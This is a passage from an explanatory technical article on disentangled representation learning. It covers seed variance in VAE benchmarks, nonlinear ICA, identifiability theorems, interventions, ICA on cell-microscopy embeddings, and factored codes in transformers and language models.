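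No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. With FactorVAE on Cars3D, runs with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good setting.

Settings and seeds thus mattered more than the method on average, but the method still had an effect, which varied widely between datasets. The method explained 1% of the variance in the β-VAE score on Cars3D and 89% on the version of dSprites with *The Scream*. That version was so difficult that reconstructions lost the shape, so differences in scores there may be weak evidence of how well a method separates factors it has learned.

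### Choosing a network without labels

Large differences between seeds would matter less if one could recognise the good networks after training. Locatello and colleagues tried several measures that don't require knowing the factors, including the reconstruction error, the complete VAE objective and the total correlation. Some correlated with the disentanglement scores on some data sets, but there was no consistent pattern.

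They also tested whether good settings carry over. They chose the method and penalty strength with the best score for one seed, on one data set and by one measure. Then they compared a network with these settings and a new seed to a randomly chosen network. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well:

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
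| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

On new data, settings chosen on labelled data did only slightly better than settings chosen at random. The main exception was transfer between dSprites and its coloured version, which are nearly the same task. Even with good settings, the user has networks trained from many seeds and no way to pick the best one.

In a longer version of the study, Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 networks on eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions.

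### Missing evidence of a benefit

Researchers had long argued that disentangled codes would make later learning easier, particularly by reducing the number of examples needed. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each network's code. Networks with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate classifiers on the dSprites variants and, to some extent, on Shapes3D, but the relation was weak or absent on the other data sets. Where it appeared, it may have been simply because the higher-scoring codes contained more information.

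"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" studied how many examples a classifier needs by dividing its accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios, though on Shapes3D they did for some disentanglement measures when the classifiers were based on decision trees.

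The ratio is an imperfect measure of efficient learning. A code that gives 30% accuracy with both 100 and 10,000 examples has a ratio of 1, while a code that gives 60% with 100 examples and 80% with 10,000 has a ratio of only 0.75. Locatello and colleagues noticed this problem with some AnnealedVAE networks, which had high ratios because they performed badly with any number of examples.

Predicting every factor separately is also only one use of a code, and the study did not test whether disentangled codes improve interpretability, fairness or the handling of unseen combinations of factors. Since few of the networks were reliably disentangled, the experiment could not show what a properly disentangled code would achieve. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this and concluded that future work should demonstrate concrete benefits instead of assuming them.

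### Replies and later methods

The study had other limits. It used one architecture, one batch size and penalty strengths fixed in advance, and a method might have done better with other settings. For example, β-TCVAE had originally used batches of 2,048 pictures, but here all methods used 64. Locatello and colleagues argued that only common settings allow a fair comparison, and they cited evidence from Chen and colleagues that small batches do little harm to β-TCVAE. On the other hand, nearly all the data sets were synthetic, with independent factors, which should have made the task easier than it would be on ordinary photographs.

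A more practical reply is to use a few labels to choose a network. The study produced 1,800 networks for each data set, and choosing one of them takes far less information than training a network from labels alone. With 100 labelled pictures, one can estimate the correlation between a factor and a coordinate to within about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish a code that matches the factors, with correlations near 1, from the spiral, whose best correlations are 0.76, but not to rank networks that are nearly equally good. This fits the earlier finding that rankings are much less stable with 100 labels than with 10,000.

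Labels remove the symmetry that the theorem relies on, because they show which of the equivalent codes matches the factors people care about. But the result is then no longer unsupervised. Locatello and colleagues objected to tuning with labels because anyone who has labels could also train on them, so the fair comparison is with methods that train on labels.

Labels can also help interpret a network after training. Barami and colleagues train one classifier per factor to find which coordinates represent it. For an earlier video model, this automatic assignment scored slightly higher than assigning the coordinates by hand, with 0.70 against 0.69 on one measure and 0.71 against 0.67 on another. The procedure cannot separate factors that the network has mixed within a single coordinate.

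Newer autoencoders restrict the code further. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines FactorVAE's independence penalty with coordinates that can take only a limited set of learned values. On Isaac3D, a set of synthetic scenes, changing one coordinate of FactorVAE sometimes changed several factors, while the new model gave more stable control over single factors. Both the new model and β-VAE had difficulty with MPI3D, which shows a robot arm. One of FactorVAE's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across the three data sets compared, so good results on one data set don't reliably predict good results on another.

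Simon and colleagues explicitly imposed the preference for perpendicular effects instead of relying on noise to produce it. They trained *normalizing flows*, networks that can be run exactly in both directions, with a penalty on effects that are not perpendicular, and report that these reliably recovered the true factors. The experiments support their theorem for data that meet its conditions. For other data, the penalty can still produce a code that looks disentangled but is wrong, and nobody could detect the error without labels or some other knowledge of the factors.

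## Assumptions that make nonlinear separation possible

The spiral code has independent coordinates and fits the data perfectly, so a learner needs further knowledge to reject it. That knowledge can be about the sources, such as how they change over time, or about the mixing function. It can also come from experiments that change one of the causes.

### Sources that change over time

For linear mixtures, the order of the samples was enough to find the missing angle, and time also helps with nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Morioka's *time-contrastive learning* relies on sources whose distributions change during the recording, as when speakers grow louder or quieter. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes the procedure. One cuts the recording into many numbered segments and trains a neural network to tell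 which segment a single time point came from. The segment numbers serve as labels, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

A small example shows why the network has to find the sources. Suppose there are two, both Gaussian with mean 0, and write vᵢ(k) for the variance of source i in segment k. If all segments are equally long, a perfectly trained network's outputs reveal how much more probable an observation x is in segment k than in segment 0:

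log p(x | k) − log p(x | 0) = ½ Σᵢ (1/vᵢ(0) − 1/vᵢ(k)) zᵢ² + constant

The mixing function does not appear on the right because it stretches and squeezes space the same way in every segment, so its effect on the probabilities cancels.

Let the two variances be (1, 1) in segment 0, (4, 2) in segment 1 and (2, 4) in segment 2. Apart from the constants, the two log ratios are

0.375z₁² + 0.25z₂² and 0.25z₁² + 0.375z₂²

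The network computes its outputs as weighted sums of the features in its last hidden layer. If that layer has two units, those units must therefore be linear mixtures of z₁² and z₂². Within each segment the squares are independent and not Gaussian, so linear ICA can separate them. The order and scale of the squares remain unknown, and so does the sign of each source.

The method fails if the voices always grow louder together. With variances of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), every log ratio depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. The spiral leaves this distance unchanged, and its coordinates are independent in all three segments, so the method cannot rule out this false solution. When the two variances change differently from each other, the spiral's coordinates become dependent in some segments.

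### Any observed extra variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the segment number with any observed variable u that affects the sources. It could be a class label, the sound that accompanies a picture, or the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment. Given u, the sources must be independent:

log p(z | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u)

Over the whole data set they may be dependent. To train the network, one takes the real pairs (x, u) and makes false pairs by shuffling the values of u among the observations. The network learns to tell real pairs from false ones, using a score of the form

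r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u)

where the hᵢ are its features and each ψᵢ is a learned function. The probability that a pair is real is 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The best possible score is log p(z | u) − log p(z), in which the effect of the mixing function again cancels. Differences between this score at two values of u are sums with one term per source, while the network can only produce sums with one term per feature. If u changes the sources in enough different ways, the two kinds of sum can agree only if each feature depends on a single source. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and an invertible h, the features then equal the sources up to order and a separate stretch of each.

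"Enough different ways" is a condition on the slope and curvature of each source's log density. For n sources, these form a list of 2n numbers at each point. At every point, there must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the 2n changes in this list, measured from the list at the first value of u, are linearly independent. Two sources need at least five values, so a label that distinguishes only day from night is not enough.

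Gaussian sources that change only in variance fail this condition, however many segments there are. The slope is −z/v and the curvature is −1/v, so at a given z the two change in the same proportion, and each source contributes one direction instead of two. This is why the earlier example needed linear ICA at the end. The full condition could hold if their means also changed, independently of the variances. The theorem also fails if the sources depend on each other in ways that u does not capture, as when two speakers react to each other within a segment.

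If u is the previous observation, the network learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from pairs taken at random times. This version, *permutation-contrastive learning*, can separate sources with identical statistics if their dependence on the past is sufficiently non-Gaussian. It can separate Gaussian sources only if each has different correlations over time, as the linear method also requires.

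### How much data this takes

These theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, estimates how many samples n the method with an extra variable needs to reach an MCC of 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ:

n ∝ (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

Here d is the number of sources, and Δ measures how much the distribution of the sources differs between the two most similar values of u. Halving the error ε takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of sources takes about twice as much. An earlier analysis by Lyu and Fu implied that the number of samples grows with 1/ε⁴, which at an error of 0.01 is 10,000 times as many as this result requires, apart from constants.

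Jiang's simulations matched the predictions for d and Δ almost exactly but did not confirm the prediction for the error. A hundredfold increase in data should reduce the error tenfold, but the fitted trend in the most successful variant implies a reduction of only about 0.6%. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect training.

A positive Δ is also too weak an assumption for the theory's upper bound. Two voices that grow louder together can have a large Δ, because their segments differ clearly, but no amount of data separates them. The argument that no method could need fewer samples is flawed too. It uses problems that differ only in the signs of shifts in the sources' means. All of them share one mixing function, whose inverse has an MCC of 1 in every case, so a learner does not have to discover the signs. The formula is at best a rough guide to how the number of samples needed grows.

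### Pairs that differ in few factors

Two pictures of the same scene can also help if only a few factors change between them. A learner can then look for a code in which few coordinates change. This rules out the spiral, because both of its coordinates change when only one factor does.

Suppose every factor sometimes changes alone, and only one coordinate of the code changes each time. If the code has as many coordinates as there are factors and loses no information, two factors can't share a coordinate. A smooth code also can't switch which coordinate represents a factor partway through a connected range of values. Each coordinate is therefore a function of one factor, and the code recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

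This argument fails for factors that always change together. If a camera moves closer between the two pictures in every pair, size and position may both change, and the learner cannot use the pairs to separate them. The learner can still separate this group from factors that stayed the same. Matthes and colleagues cite several results of this weaker kind, including some that separate content from style using altered copies of the same picture.

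### Factors that act in perpendicular directions

One can also restrict the mixing function instead of learning more about the sources. Most such restrictions concern its *Jacobian*, the table of rates of change ∂xₖ/∂zⱼ, with one row for each number in the data and one column for each factor. In the two-microphone example, the Jacobian is the matrix of mixing weights, [[2, 3], [2, 1]], but for a nonlinear function the entries change from point to point.

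Functional orthogonality requires the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular to each other everywhere. Different sets of factors can meet this requirement for the same data, as the dark bar example showed. Simon and colleagues' theorem for dependent factors therefore also requires that all combinations of factor values occur.

In their example of a ball on a rectangular field, the condition on combinations selects the coordinates x and y. If the ball landed only in a quarter of a ring around the goal, the condition would select distance and direction instead.

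In the proof, h is a function that maps one set of factors to another, where both sets meet the conditions. At every point, the Jacobian of h stretches each coordinate separately, applies a rotation or reflection, and then stretches each coordinate separately again. Factors that combine freely fill a box after suitable stretching, and h must map the faces of one box to the faces of the other. On the edges of the box, the rotation or reflection can therefore only reorder the coordinates and change their signs. A technical condition extends this result to the interior by ruling out interactions that appear only when several factors vary at once. Only the order of the factors and a stretch of each one remain ambiguous.

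If the factors are independent, the theorem does not need the condition on combinations, but at most one factor may be Gaussian. The condition matters for dependent factors such as altitude and temperature. Simon and colleagues point out that a heated room on a mountain breaks the usual relation between them. Ordinary weather readings don't include such cases, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

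In their tests on 720 normalizing flows, the penalty on non-perpendicular effects worked about equally well whether or not the factors were independent, and flows without it failed to recover the factors. The mixing functions were built to meet the orthogonality condition, so these tests don't show how often real data meet it. In a second test, they gave a β-VAE a more flexible form of noise, which removes its bias toward perpendicular effects. The DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes, which agrees with the earlier experiment by Rolínek and colleagues.

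### Factors that affect few parts of the data

Another restriction is *sparsity*, meaning that many entries of the Jacobian are zero. In the simplest case, which Matthes and colleagues call Type D, no two factors affect the same pixel. The learner looks for a decoder with the same property. If one coordinate of its code mixed two factors, it would affect the pixels of both. That would leave too few separate sets of pixels for the other coordinates, so the code could not represent all the factors.

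This theorem covers factors with several dimensions, such as all the properties of one object. The objects can be recovered up to their order and any invertible change within each object, so an object's colour and position may still be mixed. The theorem fails for shadows, reflections, transparent objects and objects that partly hide one another.

Matthes and colleagues also proved that factors can be recovered when they overlap, as long as the true factors give the sparsest possible Jacobian, a condition they call a *sparsity gap*. For example, if one factor changes pixels 1 to 5 and another changes pixels 5 to 9, any mixture of the two changes at least eight pixels, even if their effects cancel at pixel 5. A learner trained to favor sparse effects will therefore keep the two factors separate.

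A large overlap can reverse this preference. If two lamps affect five pixels at rates (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), brightening one while dimming the other by the same amount changes only two pixels. The sparsest description then uses the difference between the lamps as a factor. This can't happen with one-dimensional factors if each shares less than half of its pixels with the others.

No practical method minimises the number of nonzero entries directly. Matthes and colleagues instead used a penalty on factors that affect the same data coordinate. They tested it on synthetic data with two, three or five groups of factors. The penalty worked well for small overlaps, but as the overlap grew, training more often ended in a poor solution.

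These theorems first establish recovery near each point, but gaps in the data can prevent it from holding everywhere. Suppose at some widths a shape can be far to the left or far to the right, but not in between. The coordinate for width could then stretch the left and right groups differently, giving the same width two codes.

### Factors with diverse effects

A mixing function can also be recoverable when every factor affects every part of the data. Each row of the function's Jacobian describes how one observed feature responds to all the factors, and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) requires these rows to point in sufficiently different directions. In particular, each factor must dominate at least two features, raising one and lowering another.

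Their method trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the data while making the determinant of JᵀJ as large as possible, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. To stop the entries from growing without limit, it caps the sum of absolute values in each row. A case with two factors and four features shows why this favours separate factors. Let the rows of J be

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

The absolute values in each row add up to 1, and the determinant of JᵀJ is 4. Rotating the code by 45° turns every row into one like (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values add up to 1.41. Keeping that sum within the cap of 1 means dividing all the decoder's entries by 1.41, which reduces the determinant to 1. The method therefore selects the original code, which has the larger determinant.

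If the condition on the rows holds at every point, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a stretch of each, without assuming independence or sparsity. The condition requires at least twice as many observed features as factors, and usually many more. A lamp's brightness fails the condition because increasing it raises some pixel values and lowers none.

In a simulation with three factors, Nguyen and Fu measured how well each learned coordinate predicted its matching factor. Their method's average R² was 0.90 with 40 features, 0.71 with ten and 0.55 with three. A plain autoencoder scored 0.63, 0.63 and 0.51, so their method had lost most of its advantage by ten features. With five features, a method that favours sparse Jacobians scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for theirs.

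They also simulated the activity of 178 mouse genes controlled by five proteins that switch genes on or off. The links between proteins and genes came from a database of published experiments. The method recovered the levels of all five proteins, with an MCC of about 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparse method and 0.57 for the plain autoencoder. Gene regulation suits the assumption well because the same protein can activate some genes and repress others.

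### Changing one cause at a time

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover factors that may cause one another, along with the causal relations between them. Many of its theorems use *interventions*, which are changes to the process that determines a factor. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A *do-intervention* sets the factor to a fixed value. A *hard* intervention gives the factor a new distribution that no longer depends on its causes. A *soft* intervention changes how the factor depends on its causes but doesn't remove the dependence.

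The instrument panel that shows altitude A and temperature T illustrates what interventions reveal. Suppose that a heating and cooling system controls the temperature regardless of altitude, and has two programmes. The first produces temperatures with a mean of 20 °C and the second with a mean of 15 °C, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A network that learns to tell from photographs of the panel which programme was running must compute

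log q₁(T) − log q₂(T) = 1.25T − 21.9

The distribution of altitude cancels because it is the same under both programmes, and the effect of the mixing function cancels as well. The comparison therefore isolates temperature.

The causes may be dependent because the argument relies on one mechanism changing while the others stay the same. It holds however strongly altitude and temperature are related under ordinary conditions. It also rules out the code that a method based on independence would select, (A, E), where E is the adjusted temperature. Since T = E − A/100, the difference between the programmes depends on both coordinates of that code, although only one mechanism changed.

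A single programme is less informative. Comparing it with ordinary conditions gives log q(T) − log p(T | A), which depends on both factors. Theorems for general nonlinear mixing therefore often assume a pair of hard interventions on every factor. Acartürk and colleagues list six assumptions behind the results closest to theirs:

- Each intervention changes exactly one factor.
- It removes the influence of that factor's causes.
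- The interventions come in matched pairs.
- The two interventions in a pair differ sufficiently.
- The samples are independent.
- The number of factors is known.

Together, these assumptions make it possible to recover the factors up to their order and a stretch of each one. Each assumption may be reasonable in some setting, but a video of a moving robot can violate several at once. For example, successive frames are not independent, and a motor command may move several joints.

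Acartürk and colleagues therefore aim to recover a *block*, the set of all factors that the interventions change. Their theorem drops the first four assumptions but requires that the block contain all direct causes of its members, and that the interventions together affect the block in as many independent ways as it has factors. The block can then be separated from everything else, but its members may remain mixed with each other. If the only experiments on the instrument panel changed the temperature, the theorem would not apply, because altitude is a cause of temperature and lies outside the block.

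In a robot simulation, the method's code retained considerable information about the block even though the data violated further assumptions. This is encouraging for practical use, but it is a weaker result than separating the block from other factors.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Most users of a trained network don't know the true factors. They can, however, train the network again from a new random start and compare the two codes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model is *statistically identifiable* if all its best solutions give the same code, up to a stated class of transformations. It is *structurally identifiable* if all of them match the true factors, again up to such a class. Both definitions allow for a small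 error ε:

‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε (two trained encoders f and f′ agree)

‖h∘f − z‖ ≤ ε (an encoder f matches the truth)

Separate training runs can produce the same code without recovering the true sources. An encoder that always returned the two microphone recordings unchanged would give the same code every time and never separate the voices. Likewise, agreement between runs of sparse autoencoders does not prove that they have found the true underlying features.

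Nelson and colleagues proved that agreement follows from a condition on the later part of the network, which turns the code into the output. If two trained networks produce the same outputs, and this later part preserves small distances exactly, the distances between nearby points must be the same in both codes. The codes can then differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. If the later part changes small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the codes agree up to an error proportional to

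√(2L + L²)

For a distortion of 1%, the square root is already 0.14, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The guarantee applies to the inner layers of many kinds of network, including autoencoders, classifiers and language models, provided training determines their outputs.

To conclude that the learned factors are the true ones, and not just that different solutions agree, we must assume that the real mixing function also nearly preserves small distances. For example, in images of a white square on a black background, moving a square ten pixels wide one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels, wherever the square is. Enlarging it by one pixel changes 21 pixels, but enlarging a square 20 pixels wide by one pixel changes 41. Position therefore meets the condition when size is fixed, but size does not, although the distortion stays limited if sizes vary only moderately.

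### Linear ICA on a trained code

If a code is a rotation of the true factors, linear ICA can undo the rotation after whitening. This suggests training an ordinary autoencoder and then applying linear ICA to its code. Nelson and colleagues proved that this method nearly recovers the factors, up to order and sign, if they are independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, and neither the mixing function nor the decoder distorts small distances much. Without independence, ICA may not find the right rotation. If the mixing is strongly curved, a rotation cannot undo it.

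They first tested whether ICA makes the codes of separately trained networks match. For each pair of networks, they measured how much more closely the codes matched after the best rotation than after only reordering their coordinates. ICA, applied to each code separately, achieved nearly 60% of this improvement for *masked autoencoders* (networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture), 40% for two image classifiers and 25% for two small language models.

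On four collections of pictures with known factors, the recipe raised the average modularity of the autoencoder's code from 0.39 to 0.65. This beat the β-VAE (0.59) and β-TCVAE (0.58), although neither ICA nor the autoencoder was designed for disentanglement in pictures. The gain was largest on 3D Shapes, from 0.34 to 0.79. On the robot-arm pictures of MPI3D, the recipe scored 0.44, against 0.51 for β-TCVAE. Its codes were also less compact on average than those of the two VAEs. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the regularisation strength, so these are best-case scores, as are those of the other methods.

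### A test on cell microscopy

Nelson and colleagues also applied the recipe to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for pictures of cells. Biologists use such pictures to find out whether disabling a gene changes how cells look. The pictures often also differ because of the microscope, the laboratory or the day of the experiment, which is called a *batch effect*. A classifier may learn these differences instead of the biological ones and then fail on new batches.

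The task was to distinguish cells with a disabled gene from untreated ones. The researchers trained classifiers made of decision trees on 80% of the plates of cells and tested them on the other 20%. They compared the original code with the whitened code alone, after ICA, and after a random rotation. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated example above a random untreated one. Guessing gives 0.5.

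| Gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened and ICA | Whitened and random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA gave the best result for all six genes. Its average gain over whitening was 0.015, about half the gain from whitening itself. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, but decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit if single coordinates carry the relevant information. ICA beat the random rotation every time, which suggests that it found more useful axes.

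Nelson and colleagues also compared predictions from the most important quarter of the coordinates with predictions from the rest. The top quarter's advantage was 16% for the original code, 33% after whitening and 39% after ICA, so the information about the disabled gene became more concentrated after each step. Nobody knows the true biological factors, so these results cannot show that ICA recovered them. Four of the six genes also had only one experiment each.

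### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

The most serious objection to all these theorems is that users can rarely tell whether their data meet the conditions. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their condition on distances is hard to test. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, objects that extra variables are often unavailable and that strict conditions on the mixing function may not hold for real data. Many theories also assume that a single invertible function links all the data to the factors, which may be impossible if the data and the space of factors have different overall shapes.

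Cunningham's alternative tests only whether factors are separate near a given data point. It uses a distance measure, which can come from a trained encoder, and the curvature of the data's log density at that point. The method recovered the sources in simulations on several curved spaces, but the density and distances were known in those simulations. With real data, one would have to estimate the density first. Because the test is local, it also does not show whether a coordinate has the same meaning for distant data points.

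Good fit to the data is not evidence that the assumptions hold. In the experiments by Simon and colleagues, flows trained with and without the penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those trained with the penalty recovered the factors. Poor fit is more informative, because if no sufficiently flexible network with perpendicular effects can reproduce the data, the true mixing function probably does not have them either.

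Some assumptions are easier to check than others. Researchers can measure whether a recording changes between segments, and an experimenter usually knows which control they adjusted. It is much harder to find out whether unobserved sources are independent within a segment, or whether a heater affected anything besides temperature.

New interventions offer the most direct check of what a coordinate represents. If it represents temperature, operating a heater not used in training should change it and leave the altitude coordinate unchanged. The experimenter must be able to change one factor without changing the others, but doesn't need to know the true value of every factor in every picture. Changing a single factor is often impossible with archived photographs or text.

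## Whether trained networks factor their codes unprompted

The methods described so far are designed to separate factors. Most neural networks learn other tasks, such as predicting the next word, and their training doesn't directly reward a factored code. They might still develop one if it makes the task easier.

### Five hidden processes

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers and artificial text. Language models read and write text in units called *tokens*. To generate the text, five random processes run side by side, each emitting one symbol per step. Three of them have three possible symbols, and the other two have four. Every combination of five symbols has its own token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer receives only token numbers and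 learns to predict the next one. The token numbers don't show that, for example, tokens 346 and 347 share four of their five symbols.

Each process has a hidden state that its symbols reveal only partly, so an ideal predictor must keep a probability for every possible state. A process with three states needs three probabilities. They add up to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. (The processes with four symbols have no finite list of states, but the information needed to predict each of them also varies in two dimensions.)

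For five processes with three states each, a joint code has one number for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. These numbers have a fixed total, so the code varies in 242 dimensions. A factored code describes each process separately and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

The factored code can be as informative as one that stores the probability of every combination of states. Suppose two processes have two states each, and the first state has probability 0.8 in one process and 0.3 in the other. If the processes are independent given the tokens so far, the four combinations have probabilities 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14. These can be calculated from 0.8 and 0.3, so storing them too would add no information.

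The next token must preserve this property. When it arrives, the predictor multiplies the probability of each combination by how well that combination explains the token. If this second number is also a product, with one part for each process, the result is again a product, and the predictor can update each process on its own. Shai and colleagues call the processes *conditionally independent* when every token x acts on them separately:

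T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix that updates the joint code after token x, and ⊗ combines the smaller matrices for the separate processes by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the others. The processes may still influence each other through the symbols they emit. Shai and colleagues proved that the factored code loses no information if T⁽ˣ⁾ and the starting probabilities are both products of this kind.

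### Dimensions and angles

The main model had four layers and a residual stream with 120 dimensions. To measure how many of those dimensions it used, Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in its activity after the last layer. The theory predicts 10 for a factored code and 135 for a joint one. The count was about 100 before training and 11 after.

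Models with 480-dimensional streams still developed the factored code, although they had ample room for the complete joint code. Factoring therefore doesn't require a stream too small to hold the joint code, as the 120-dimensional stream was. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference.

A low dimension count does not show that each process has its own subspace, so the researchers tested this by holding the symbols of four processes fixed and varying those of the fifth. They subtracted the average activity for each fixed setting, which left only the variation due to the fifth process, and repeated this for every process. The five sets of activity needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. A direct measure of overlap showed that the two main directions for each process had become nearly perpendicular to those for the others.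 The dimension counts could not establish this, because two lines that meet at 30° also span two dimensions.

The form of the output may explain part of this result. When the processes are independent, the log probability of the next token is a sum of five terms, one for each symbol, so the scores for all 432 tokens can vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions. A transformer computes these scores as weighted sums of its final activity, so accurate prediction alone favours a small, additive code in the last layer.

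Two other findings are harder to explain this way. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, with the symbol from one process determining how the next behaved. The scores could then vary in up to 35 dimensions, but the model again used about 10. The learned *embedding*, the list of numbers the transformer first uses to represent each token, was also factored. Its roughly 12 important directions grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols before any layer had processed them.

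### When the factored code predicts worse

Shai and colleagues then made the factored code inadequate by replacing a share ε of the tokens with random ones. The predictor can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty makes the processes dependent given the tokens seen so far. Suppose there is an even chance that the last token was genuine. If it was, two processes are each in their first state with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.5. The chance that both are in their first state is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.53. Each process on its own is in its first state with probability 0.7, so a code that stores the two probabilities separately gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 instead.

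Within a few hundred steps, training compressed the activity to about ten dimensions at every noise level from 0.1% to 50%. The code stayed close to that size with up to 5% noise, but at higher levels it gradually expanded as the model learned to use the links between processes. Even at the highest noise levels, the final code resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of a built-in preference for factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. The experiment clearly shows that the model learns the factored code first, but not that training favors this code over a more accurate one. Early in training, the model had not yet learned a better code, and the factored one was already reducing its errors.

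The results partly hold for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry their activity forward. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network, spread their activity more widely even with 32 units. All of these networks were closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

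*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) suggests that training a recurrent network's internal connections helps keep its code factored. It compares a fully trained network with one in which only the input and output weights were trained. Both codes looked factored after one observation. By the last observation, the partly trained network's code had become entangled, while the fully trained network's code remained factored.

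All these networks were small, and the researchers wrote the processes themselves, so they knew which factors to look for. The causes of ordinary text are unknown and rarely independent.

### Two timers in pretrained language models

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) looked for factoring in ten existing language models with about one to seven billion parameters. They wrote documents of 48 short sentences in which the language switched between English and German every three sentences and the topic changed every four. The two factors were the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change, neither of which was stated in the documents.

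For each of these timers, the researchers averaged the activity in a middle layer for the values 0, 1 and 2. The three averages define a plane. They then removed this plane from the activity and trained a new linear readout on what was left:

| | Accuracy before removal | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic timer | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

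Guessing gives 33.3%. Each timer therefore depended mainly on its own plane, although the topic timer was hard to read in the first place.

The smallest angle between the planes averaged 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes and 90° for perpendicular ones. Each plane also contained some information about the other plane's timer. The two timers' effects on the activity were mostly additive. Interactions between them accounted for 10% of the variance among the nine combinations of values, compared with about 5% expected from sampling error alone and about 50% from shuffled labels. Zhang and Marin-Llobet call this approximate factorisation.

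It is unclear whether the models use these planes. Moving the activity from one timer value to another changed the readout as intended in 94% of cases. But when the researchers shifted the language timer from 1 to 2, the models' preference for an English or German continuation showed no consistent change specific to that timer. They tested the effect on this preference with only that one shift, at one layer and one position, so other parts of the network may carry the information that the output depends on.

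### An argument that generalisation requires factoring

If factored codes help networks handle new combinations of factors, networks that handle them well should have such codes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They consider a fixed encoder and a linear readout that classifies each factor, and they require three things:

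- *Divisibility*: the readout can express every combination of factor values.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classifies all the others correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every picture.

The theorem covers k factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The permitted training sets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those with one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. Under these conditions, the code for a combination c must be a sum with one vector per factor:

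f(x_c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

Switching a factor from one value to the other must also change the code in a direction perpendicular to the change produced by switching any other factor.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. This boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. If the boundary must stay the same whichever combinations are missing from training, all the examples must lie equally close to it. Changing a picture's colour then moves its code straight across the colour boundary, and changing its shape moves the code parallel to that boundary.

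If a code represents two factors, color and shape, with a red square at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0), a red circle at (0, 2) and a blue circle at (2, 2), then the widest-margin boundary between red and blue is the vertical line x = 1, whichever three of these points are used for training.

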